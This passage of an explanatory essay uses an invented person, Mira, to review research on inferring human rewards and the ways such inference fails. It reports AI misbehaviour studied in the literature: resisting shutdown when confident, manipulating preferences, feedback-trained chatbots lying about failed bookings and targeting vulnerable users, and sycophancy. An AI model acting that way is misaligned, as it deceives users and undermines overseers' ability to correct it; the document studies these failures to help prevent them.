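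This effect, called choice blindness, shows that a fluent explanation doesn't prove a person knows why they chose something. But the experiments used quick choices with few consequences, so they don't suggest that Mira would fail to notice if her cousin turned up for a run instead of her friend.

People also make mistakes about how future events will feel. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that young professors expected to be much less happy in the years after being refused a permanent post than after getting one. Former colleagues who had been refused were not significantly less happy than those who had succeeded. In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues challenged this line of research, arguing that people often predict how they will feel about an event, while researchers later measure how happy they are in general. When both questions were about the event, people predicted how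 strongly they would feel much more accurately. Gilbert and Wilson disputed that conclusion.

In 2011, Matthew Ruby and colleagues found a smaller error that is more relevant to Mira's evenings. People underestimated how much they would enjoy exercise, apparently because they focused on the unpleasant first few minutes. If the AI asked Mira while she was on the sofa whether she would enjoy a run, she might say no but enjoy it if she went.

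The wording of a question can change the answer too. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults in 1985 how much television they watched each day. When the lowest option was "up to half an hour", 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". An AI that asked Mira how much time she would freely spend on something could get very different answers from two reasonable-looking scales.

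In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment, 72% of people preferred a certain outcome to a gamble when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but only 22% did when it described the same outcomes as deaths. A large 2014 replication found an effect about half the size.

The AI could allow for some of this by giving Mira's answers a lower $\beta$ than her choices. This works for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many questions, but not for mistakes that always go in the same direction. If Mira always underestimates how much she will enjoy running, a lower $\beta$ only makes the AI slower to reach the wrong conclusion. To correct the error, the AI has to compare her predictions with ratings she gives during or straight after her runs.

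### Interviews by language models

Language models can ask open questions and adapt to the answers, so an AI no longer needs a trained interviewer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this questioning, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE), with 388 people. GPT-4 questioned some of them for up to five minutes, while others wrote down their preferences or labelled examples. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then estimated how likely each person was to say yes to new examples.

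GPT-4 generated open questions, yes-or-no questions or examples for the person to judge. In seven of ten comparisons that took speed into account, these methods did better than having people write down their preferences. For article recommendations, open questions also did significantly better than having people label articles from an existing collection. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing down their preferences, and often less demanding.

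The email task also showed how a stated rule can mislead. One person wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu", which a model that took the rule literally would have rejected. Li and colleagues only prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions, and didn't have it calculate expected information gain. They suggested that later systems could measure their uncertainty explicitly.

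Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer a long survey as each person interviewed. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original 2024 version reported about 85% accuracy when the model had the interviews, compared with about 70% when it had only facts such as age and sex. These percentages are relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so 85% doesn't mean the model got 85 out of 100 answers right.

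*Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. It reports that models of these people, known as digital twins, reached 87% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers.

Such figures are less impressive given how well a program can do with no information about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from that dataset to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' answers. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Models that knew only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the people scored 0.734.

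Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for models given only demographic details. The extra information therefore made the twins slightly better at capturing differences between people, even though it hardly changed their accuracy.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, investigated what the twins were missing by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's difference from that average. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the language models in all four datasets.

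Some of the differences from the average were noise, since people answered differently when the researchers asked them again. But about 61% of the variation in these differences was stable. Nearly 55 percentage points of that was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. Only about 6 points came from a general tendency to give high or low answers.

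The language model recovered about a tenth of the stable, question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Richer descriptions of the person helped a little. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better in one of the datasets, and two models did worse after further training on human answers.

An AI would need to predict this kind of variation to find someone's reward sources. Knowing that Mira is outgoing, 34 and fairly anxious may help it guess that she likes company, but not that she loves one stretch of the river. Ahn and colleagues found that the models predicted people's support for policies much better than their answers to other questions, even though the question-specific part of the answers was about equally stable in both. A description of a person can help only if it contains something relevant to the question,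 so to learn about the river, an AI would have to ask Mira about the places she likes.

The language model may also fail to use information that it has. In the Twin-2K-500 data, a simple statistical method explained about 15% of the differences from the average, compared with 5% for the language model. Both had the same records of the person, but the statistical method was also trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

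Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the new results are more encouraging. They now report how often the model chose the person's exact answer:

| What the model or person used | Correct answers, General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
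| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Accuracy was originally reported relative to people's own consistency. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on that measure, so it can make a model look much better than it is. But the interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency. The better results may come from the newer model, from richer information or from the survey's focus on attitudes, which Ahn and colleagues also found easier to predict. Nobody has yet run the same test on both sets of people to separate these explanations.

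The interviews didn't have to be long to be useful. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The transcripts directly stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. An AI might therefore learn a lot from interviewing Mira for half an hour, at least about her opinions.

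### From answers to rewards

The same people also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 for a program that predicted the average choice for everyone. People repeated their own choices with an error of 0.21, so their behaviour was stable enough to be partly predictable. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

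Predicting choices in these games would not be enough to identify rewards either, but it is closer to that task than predicting survey answers. A perfect simulation of one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would praise the stockings on the right and deny that their position mattered. Its answers would match the shopper's but would be wrong about what had influenced the choice. Similarly, if Mira believes she runs to stay fit, an AI that simulates her perfectly will say the same, even if she would stop as soon as her friend moved away.

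An interview is more useful to the AI as a source of hypotheses. If Mira talks for ten minutes about mending bicycles with her grandfather, the AI could suggest an evening at a repair workshop, which it wouldn't have thought of without asking her, and ask her during the evening how she feels. Later it could offer her a second evening there on the condition that she finishes her tax return first. If she enjoys the first evening and gets the tax return done early, the AI has evidence that doesn't depend on her explanation.

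## What happens when the inferred sources are incomplete or wrong?

The AI will get something wrong about what rewards Mira, however carefully it watches and questions her. Many mistakes would do her little harm, such as sending her to a repair workshop she finds dull. But if the AI searches for the schedule that scores highest on its own account of her rewards, it may well choose one that scores highly only because the account is wrong.

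### A source the AI missed

Suppose Mira has 10 free hours a week to divide between company and solitude, and she needs both. Her utility, a measure of how well her week goes overall, is ln(company) + ln(solitude), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. The AI has discovered that company rewards her but not that solitude does, so it maximises ln(company).

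| Hours of company | Hours of solitude | The AI's score | Mira's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | about 0 |

If Mira starts with 2 hours of company, the AI helps her at first. Her utility rises along with the AI's score until she has 5 hours of each. After that, the score keeps rising while her utility falls, and at 8 hours of company her utility is back to its starting level. An AI that judged its account of her by the early weeks would have good reason to continue.

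Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person is better off with more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. A machine keeps raising its score on a fixed goal that includes only some of these attributes. If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal, and score higher.

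This isn't always harmful. If an hour alone were always worth exactly as much to Mira as an hour of company, her utility would be 10 however the AI divided her time. For serious harm, trading one attribute for another must eventually lower the person's utility, as it does with the logarithms, and a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level. With 36 seconds of solitude a week, Mira's utility would be about −2.3, and it would keep falling without limit as her time alone approached zero.

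The loss is bounded if Mira is guaranteed some solitude. Suppose she walks to work alone for one of those 10 hours and the AI can't change that. The worst possible split is then 9 hours to 1, which gives a utility of 2.20. A real person's utility probably wouldn't fall without limit for lack of solitude either, so the logarithm exaggerates the extreme case. But 2.20 is already well below the 2.77 she had before the AI started helping.

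Choosing better attributes may not be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only two of these in its goal. In the simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls steeply, whichever two they choose.

### When a means looks rewarding

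A wrong entry on the list, such as a means the AI has mistaken for an end, can also do a lot of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a model with only three states to show that even slight confusion between the two can be very harmful, although an AI that rewards the means might seem to head in the same direction as the person.

To put their model in terms of Mira's life, suppose a trip to the mountains with her friend is worth 100 to her, an ordinary evening is worth 0, and an evening spent planning the trip is worth −1, because she hates timetables. The trip follows after one evening of planning. Then 100 ordinary evenings pass, on average, before her friend is free again.

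If we count the trip as one step, a full cycle takes 102 steps and is worth 99, or about 0.97 per step. Planning every evening and never going is the worst possible schedule, worth −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues describe the AI's confusion as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value function $V$:

$$\hat r(s) = (1-\kappa)\,r(s) + \kappa\,V(s)$$

The degree of confusion, $\kappa$, ranges from just above 0 to 1. A planning evening has a value about 97 higher than an ordinary one, because a trip comes next. If we set the value of an ordinary evening to 0 and $\kappa$ to 0.03, the AI's reward for planning is $0.97\times(-1)+0.03\times97$, or about 1.9. The best schedule scores only about 1.0 per step by the same measure, so the AI would have Mira plan the trip every evening for ever. In this example, any $\kappa$ above about 0.02 has this effect.

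This small error matters because Mira can plan every evening but can take the trip only once in 102 steps. The trip adds less than 1 per step to the average, so a mistaken reward of 1.9 available every evening outweighs it. An AI that made only small changes to Mira's routine might never discover endless planning, but a strong optimiser would. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the most rewarding situations are hard to revisit and some unrewarding steps towards them are easy to repeat.

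Potential shaping also rewarded Mira for lacing her shoes, but it subtracts that reward if she gives up, and without discounting it adds no reward for staying in the same state. The confused reward function, by contrast, rewards her again every evening.

Common training methods can produce this confusion because they ignore that people comparing two short sequences of events also consider what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if such a method learns from comparisons of single steps that start in the same situation, and has unlimited data that link all the situations, it learns the value function itself, which is complete confusion. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

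Marklund and colleagues find a real case in a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it got a high learned reward for being on the way to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. It keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and it would get no more reward.

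The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned reward functions won't fit their definition exactly. The therapist is hypothetical, and the agent on the ladder did no harm. Still, Mira's evenings have the properties the researchers warn about, because much of what she looks forward to happens rarely, while she prepares for it often.

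### A wrong model of how Mira plans

Behaviour alone can't reveal Mira's planner, so the AI has to assume one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. If the AI assumes Mira always chooses the best option, that assumption must be exactly right. If it uses the Boltzmann model instead, it will still learn which course of action is best for her even if her choices don't follow the formula, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. But to be sure of ranking every course of action correctly, the AI can be wrong only about $\beta$.

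Neither model is robust to errors about her discount factor $\gamma$ or the consequences of her actions. But Skalse and Abate required an exactly correct answer, and they supposed that a nearly correct $\gamma$ would give a nearly correct reward function.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a small error in the assumptions does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in $\gamma$ or in the assumed consequences of actions, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very large.

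This can happen with Mira's shoes. Suppose her $\gamma$ is 0.98 and the AI assumes 0.99. One of the reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well has a potential of 1,000 for standing in laced shoes. Lacing them then gives a reward of $0.99\times1{,}000=990$, and each further moment of standing there gives a penalty of 10. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to exactly 990, so the potential has no effect on the behaviour the AI predicts. With Mira's real $\gamma$ of 0.98, the penalties add up to only 490, so lacing her shoes and standing in the hall for ever is worth 500, while a run is still worth 1.

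A sensible algorithm would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000 when 0 fits just as well. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict what usually happens. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting which reward functions the AI may consider could exclude such cases, but the true reward function would have to remain among those allowed.

They also prove that a small misreading of Mira's behaviour can reverse the ranking. If a run is worth 0.01 more to her than staying at home, she runs with probability 0.505 when $\beta$ is 2. If it is worth 0.01 less, the probability is 0.495. The AI could easily confuse the two cases, but the mistake would reduce her reward by only 0.01 an evening. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly concede in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the proof in their longer treatment relies on reward functions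 very close to zero, which they expect to be unlikely.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they identify assumptions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that the result requires a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases. They also object to comparing reward functions number by number, since doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any rankings.

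In experiments reported in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice greatly harmed inference, both in randomly generated problems and in a driving simulation. But if the AI knew the type of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, it often did much better, even when it was wrong about the degree. An AI that serves Mira would therefore probably benefit more from finding out which biases she has than from measuring each one precisely.

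A more realistic planner may still not be enough. Behavioural scientists have evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means a one-day delay matters much more to them tomorrow than a year from now. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that even an AI that models this discounting correctly generally can't learn enough about such people's rewards from their behaviour to identify the best course of action.

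### Leaving room for unknown sources

The AI could plan for the possibility that it has missed something. Suppose it gives a probability $p$ to Mira needing her remaining hours, for some purpose it hasn't identified, as much as she needs company. It would then maximise ln(company) + $p$ ln(remaining hours), which leaves her $10p/(1+p)$ hours free.

If $p$ is 10%, she gets about 55 minutes to herself and a utility of 2.11, which is worse than her old life but far better than a schedule with no time alone. If $p$ is 50%, she gets 3 hours and 20 minutes and a utility of 3.10, close to the best possible. If $p$ is 1%, she gets 6 minutes, and her utility is again about 0. Slight doubt therefore protects her very little, and even strong doubt helps only if the AI guesses correctly what the unknown source depends on. For example, if Mira misses the river, free time elsewhere won't replace it.

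Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that leaves every attribute outside its goal unchanged, so that any progress towards the goal is a real gain. Suppose Mira spends 2 hours with friends, 6 alone and 2 waiting for buses. If the AI lets her spend the waiting time with friends instead and leaves her solitude untouched, her utility rises from 2.48 to 3.18. But the AI doesn't know that it should preserve her solitude, so it would have to avoid changing almost anything in her life. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

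Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the goal frequently, so that it always covers whatever would benefit the person most at the moment. When Mira has 2 hours of company and 8 of solitude, a little more company is worth 0.5 per hour to her and a little more solitude is worth 0.125, so "more company" is a good goal until she reaches 5 hours of each. They prove that a machine with such a goal makes the person better off if it doesn't waste what it takes from the other attributes and doesn't move too far between updates. If the machine might be wasteful, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

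The speed limit would help Mira most. If the AI moved one hour a week from solitude to company, she would have several weeks to notice that her life was getting crowded, even if she had never thought of solitude as something she needed. If it rearranged her whole month overnight, her first complaint might come too late.

### Testing by intervention

Successful predictions are weak evidence that the AI's account of Mira is complete. When she has 2 hours of company, the AI correctly predicts that she would welcome a third, but she would welcome it whether or not she also needs solitude. Skalse and Abate likewise find that the standard models leave too much ambiguity to guarantee that an inferred reward function will lead to good behaviour in a new environment.

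The AI should therefore try changes and see how they turn out, and how much it learns depends on which schedules it tries. Suppose Mira has 3 hours of company and 7 of solitude, and the AI moves an hour from company to solitude. If only company matters, as the AI believes, her utility should fall by 0.41. It actually falls by 0.27, and she would probably not notice the difference. But if she has 9 hours of company and 1 of solitude, the AI predicts that the same change will lower her utility by 0.12, when it actually raises it by 0.58. So the AI would learn most by trying, for a single week, the kind of schedule it plans to make permanent. One bad week is a modest sacrifice for this information, provided that Mira has agreed to it.

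The AI could also check whether planning still appeals to Mira when no trip can follow, but this test would have to be quite precise. In the mountain example, the AI goes wrong if it overestimates the reward for planning by about 2, on a scale where the trip is worth 100. A rating from 0 to 10 would be too coarse to detect an error that small, so a direct question about timetables might work better.

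### Would the AI accept a correction?

If these precautions fail, Mira needs to be able to stop the AI. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied whether a machine would let her, using a model called the off-switch game. The machine has a plan whose worth to the person, $U$, it doesn't know for certain. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a result of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows good plans and stops bad ones, then

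$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The left side is the expected result of waiting, and the right side is the best the machine can expect without waiting. Waiting is never worse, and it is better if the plan could turn out good or bad.

For example, the AI is deciding whether to sign Mira up for a weekly club dinner. It estimates a 70% chance that the dinner is worth 2 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. If it signs her up without asking, the expected result is 0.5. If it asks, she will refuse whenever the dinner would be bad for her, so the expected result is 1.4. Even if she judges wrongly one time in ten, the expected result of asking is still 1.17.

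Now suppose the AI is 99% sure that the dinner is worth 2. Signing her up is worth 1.95, and asking is worth only 1.78, because the AI expects her mistakes to do more harm than its own. The AI therefore has a reason not to ask, even if its confidence is misplaced.

An AI can easily become confident in a wrong inference. Suppose Mira likes exertion but is afraid of running alone in the dark, and the AI has never considered that fear. After she chooses coffee with her friend over a solo evening run four times, the AI puts the odds at about 3,000 to 1 that she cares about company and not exertion.

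If the AI then proposes replacing all her exercise with coffee, Mira will refuse. Suppose the AI expects her to refuse a good plan 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Her refusal reduces the odds that the plan is good by a factor of 9, to about 330 to 1, so the AI concludes that she is almost certainly making a mistake. She would have to refuse four times before it judged the plan to be probably bad. Even then, it would infer that she simply likes exertion, and might book her a run alone after dark.

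In the off-switch game, the AI has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain, and here it has become certain while still being wrong. Reserving some probability for unlisted explanations would keep it uncertain for longer, as long as evidence for the listed ones couldn't use up the reserve. It would be safer to make the AI stop whenever Mira tells it to, whatever it believes about her reasons. She would then sometimes block plans that would have been good for her, but that seems acceptable when the plans are only for someone's evenings.

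Designers would have to build such a rule so that it doesn't depend on the inferred rewards. Marklund and colleagues describe how those rewards could undermine it. If Mira wants the AI to shut down, each step towards shutting down has value for her, and an AI that confuses value with reward will get a little reward for every step. It would then have a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

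### What people would still have to check

Even if an AI ran the search Sotala proposes, researchers would still have to check the assumptions behind it. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Researchers could have the AI repeat its inference with several plausible discount rates and several kinds of planner, and distrust any source that appears in only some of the results. Skalse and Abate also recommend examining learned reward functions carefully before relying on them, and combining behavioural data with other kinds.

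To look for missed sources, someone would have to track parts of Mira's life that the AI's account doesn't mention, such as her sleep, time alone and family visits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that an optimiser takes resources from whatever is missing from its goal, so anything that has dropped sharply since the AI began managing her calendar may be a source it has missed.

Researchers could also test the search by planting errors. They could set up a game whose payoffs they know, leave one source of payoff out of the AI's records, and see whether the AI reports that something is missing or confidently explains the players' behaviour without it. They could test the off switch by giving an AI a false account of a volunteer, with enough misleading evidence to make it certain of that account, and checking whether it still stops when the volunteer tells it to.

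None of this would show them whether Mira's weeks had got better. Only she can judge that, and somebody other than the AI should ask her, because an AI that was sure of its account might dismiss her complaints as mistakes.

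## What happens when the AI can change or exploit what rewards the person?

Knowing exactly what rewards Mira would not make the AI safe for her. If the AI's score depends on how much reward she gets, it can raise that score either by giving her more of what she likes or by changing her tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Shifting a taste and then satisfying it

Suppose the AI is planning ten evenings for Mira. An evening with her friend is now worth 3 to her, and an evening of short videos is worth 1. But after two evenings of videos that the AI has picked because they are hard to stop watching, a video evening will be worth 5 and an evening with her friend only 2.

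If the AI arranges for Mira to see her friend every evening, she gets a total reward of 30. If it spends two evenings shifting her taste, for a reward of 1 each, and then satisfies the new taste eight times, she gets 42. An AI that maximises her reward as she experiences it would therefore choose the videos, and its estimate of what she enjoys would be correct every evening.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome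 when she made the request.

### Would she approve?

As a safeguard against this, the AI in Sotala's 2016 paper would judge its own actions by the same values it uses to judge outcomes. If it were considering rewriting someone's brain to increase their reward, it would check whether that fit the person's values and reject the plan if it didn't. Sotala took the idea partly from Paul Christiano's proposal for AI systems that do what a person would approve of. In the example, Mira would refuse to let the AI hook her on videos, so it would have to book her friend.

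The safeguard is weaker against gradual change. Mira might agree to one short video after dinner. A week later her taste has shifted slightly, and she uses that new taste to judge whether two videos would be all right. She could approve every step towards a life that she would have refused at the start. The AI could prevent this by always consulting her original values, but then she could never outgrow them.

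Sotala also suggests that when a person's conflicting values could settle in several ways, the AI might nudge the person towards whichever set is easiest to fulfil, as long as their present values endorse the nudging. He expects some people to refuse, because they want the values that do the most good or because they would rather resolve their conflicts alone. The nudging could be kind to someone who is torn and doesn't mind help.

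But if losing an argument weakens an intuition, as he suggests, an AI that chooses the order of the dilemmas has more control than the person may realise. Suppose Mira's loyalty has strength 5, her wish for rest 4 and her ambition 3, and that losing halves an intuition's strength. The AI first asks whether she should keep a promise to her friend when she is tired. Loyalty wins, and rest drops to 2. It then asks whether she should give up her free Sundays for extra work, and ambition beats rest 3 to 2. If it had asked about Sundays first, rest would have won 4 to 3.

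Mira would probably approve of both questions, since both are fair to ask. But she might not approve if the AI chose their order because an ambitious Mira is easier to please. So the approval test would have to cover the whole sequence and the AI's reason for choosing it. The AI could also work through both orders and tell her that they lead to different answers.

### Learning processes that the learner can rig

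An AI that learns a reward function while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking the mother teaches the child nothing and only secures the career with the higher reward.

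They call a learning process like this riggable. A process is unriggable if the AI's choice of actions makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h_n) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here $h_m$ is what has happened so far, $h_n$ is a complete history, and $e(h_n)$ is the average of the reward functions the process considers possible after that history. If the child thought each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the process would be unriggable, because asking either parent would give an even chance of each career.

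Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black in a chess game, and the AI gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. This is not rigging, because there is an even chance that its reward will depend on a win for white whether or not it makes the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap.

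Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts that the AI can discover but not alter. The child's question meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because either parent will then give the same answer.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The agent's learning rule counted the two careers as equally likely until it asked, so the agent avoided both parents and took the money. The learning rule put its reward at 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. An AI that had hooked Mira on videos could have the same reason not to ask whether she misses her friend.

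Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on what would have happened without the AI. If someone tells an AI to maximise whatever reward a note in an envelope specifies in an hour, the AI can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the note someone would have written if nobody had switched the AI on, writing its own note achieves nothing. Mira's AI could similarly try to satisfy the tastes she would have had without it, although it would have to estimate them.

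The remedy requires people to decide in advance what counts as the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Mira needs to be able to correct the AI, but each chance to correct it also gives it an incentive to influence her.

### Which of her tastes should count?

Carroll and colleagues tackle the same problem by letting the reward function itself change. They write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including moods and beliefs. An AI that counts each evening by Mira's taste on that evening maximises

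$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Replacing $\theta_t$ with her first state, or with her last, gives a different objective. For the ten evenings, the choice decides which plan wins:

| Taste used to judge all ten evenings | Friend every evening | Videos every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste on each evening | 30 | 42 |
| Her taste at the end | 30 | 50 |
| Her taste at the start | 30 | 10 |

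Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to judging each recommendation by the person's taste at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to judging by the person's final taste, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

The result of judging by the person's starting taste depends on when the AI arrives, even though this method looks safest in the table. If Mira were already hooked, the videos would score 50 and her friend 20 by her starting taste, and the AI would try to keep her hooked. Judging by starting taste can also make someone miserable. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An AI that followed only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

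Perhaps the AI should plan only a short way ahead. Over three evenings, the friend plan gives Mira 9 and the video plan 7, so the AI would leave her taste alone. Over five evenings, the friend plan gives her 15 and the video plan 17, so the AI would change it. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible tastes and a change that can't be undone. They prove that a long enough plan will always include the change if the new taste allows a higher long-run average reward than the AI could achieve without the change.

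Short plans have a different weakness. Clickbait brings an immediate reward, but it later makes people stop trusting the recommendations. An AI that planned only for tonight would choose clickbait every night, while one that planned further ahead might avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Three of the other objectives also have drawbacks. The AI could try to satisfy the tastes Mira would have had without it, but then it couldn't help her improve on them. It could avoid changing how her tastes develop, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this leaves it nothing to do. Or someone could decide which of her possible tastes are the right ones, but that requires the judgement that the formal objective was meant to replace.

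Their most cautious proposal allows a plan only if it scores at least as high as having no AI by every taste Mira could have. Suppose that without the AI she would see her friend on five of the ten evenings and spend the others doing something worth 0. That would score 15 by her present taste and 10 by her hooked taste. The AI may arrange for her to see her friend every evening, because that would score 30 by her present taste and 20 by her hooked taste. It may not arrange ten evenings of videos, because they would score only 10 by her present taste, less than the 15 she would get without the AI.

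Carroll and colleagues worry mainly that this rule is too strict, because tastes that disagree sharply may leave inaction as the only permitted choice. But for Mira it may be too lenient. A plan of seven evenings of videos and three with her friend scores 16 by her present taste and 41 by her hooked taste, so it passes too. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other permitted plan be better by one taste and at least as good by the rest, but the plan meets that requirement as well. The rule compares outcomes with the AI to outcomes without it, so the worse Mira's life was beforehand, the more freedom the AI has to change her.

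All eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare either allow influence that seems wrong or risk making the AI nearly useless. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose tastes change, even with no theory of which tastes should count. But a designer still has to make that judgement, whichever objective they choose.

### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

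Recommenders, which choose posts and videos, are the systems most like Mira's evening planner. In 2022, Micah Carroll and others found in simulations that recommenders trained for long-term engagement could steer their users' preferences, and that penalising unwanted shifts reduced the steering. Evidence from real users is less dramatic. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

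Ranking by engagement can still serve people badly. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's algorithm amplified angry political posts and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. The system exploited people's reactions without giving them what they said they wanted, but the study doesn't show that it made them easier to satisfy. Three months may be too short to see such a change in adults who have already used ranked feeds for years.

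Language models have learned much cruder tactics in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in that weather. In another setting, it learned to encourage people who were tempted by drugs or violence.

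When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot also learned to recognise and target them using hints in their background, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Removing bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem.

Williams and colleagues don't claim that most people give feedback like this. They had another model write a background for each vulnerable user that implied the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which may have made these users easier to spot than real ones. Still, a chatbot would probably learn more about Mira's weak points from an accurate map of her reward sources than from a few hints.

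A milder version of the same problem reached users in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible. But before the release, the new model had done well in trials with users, while some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

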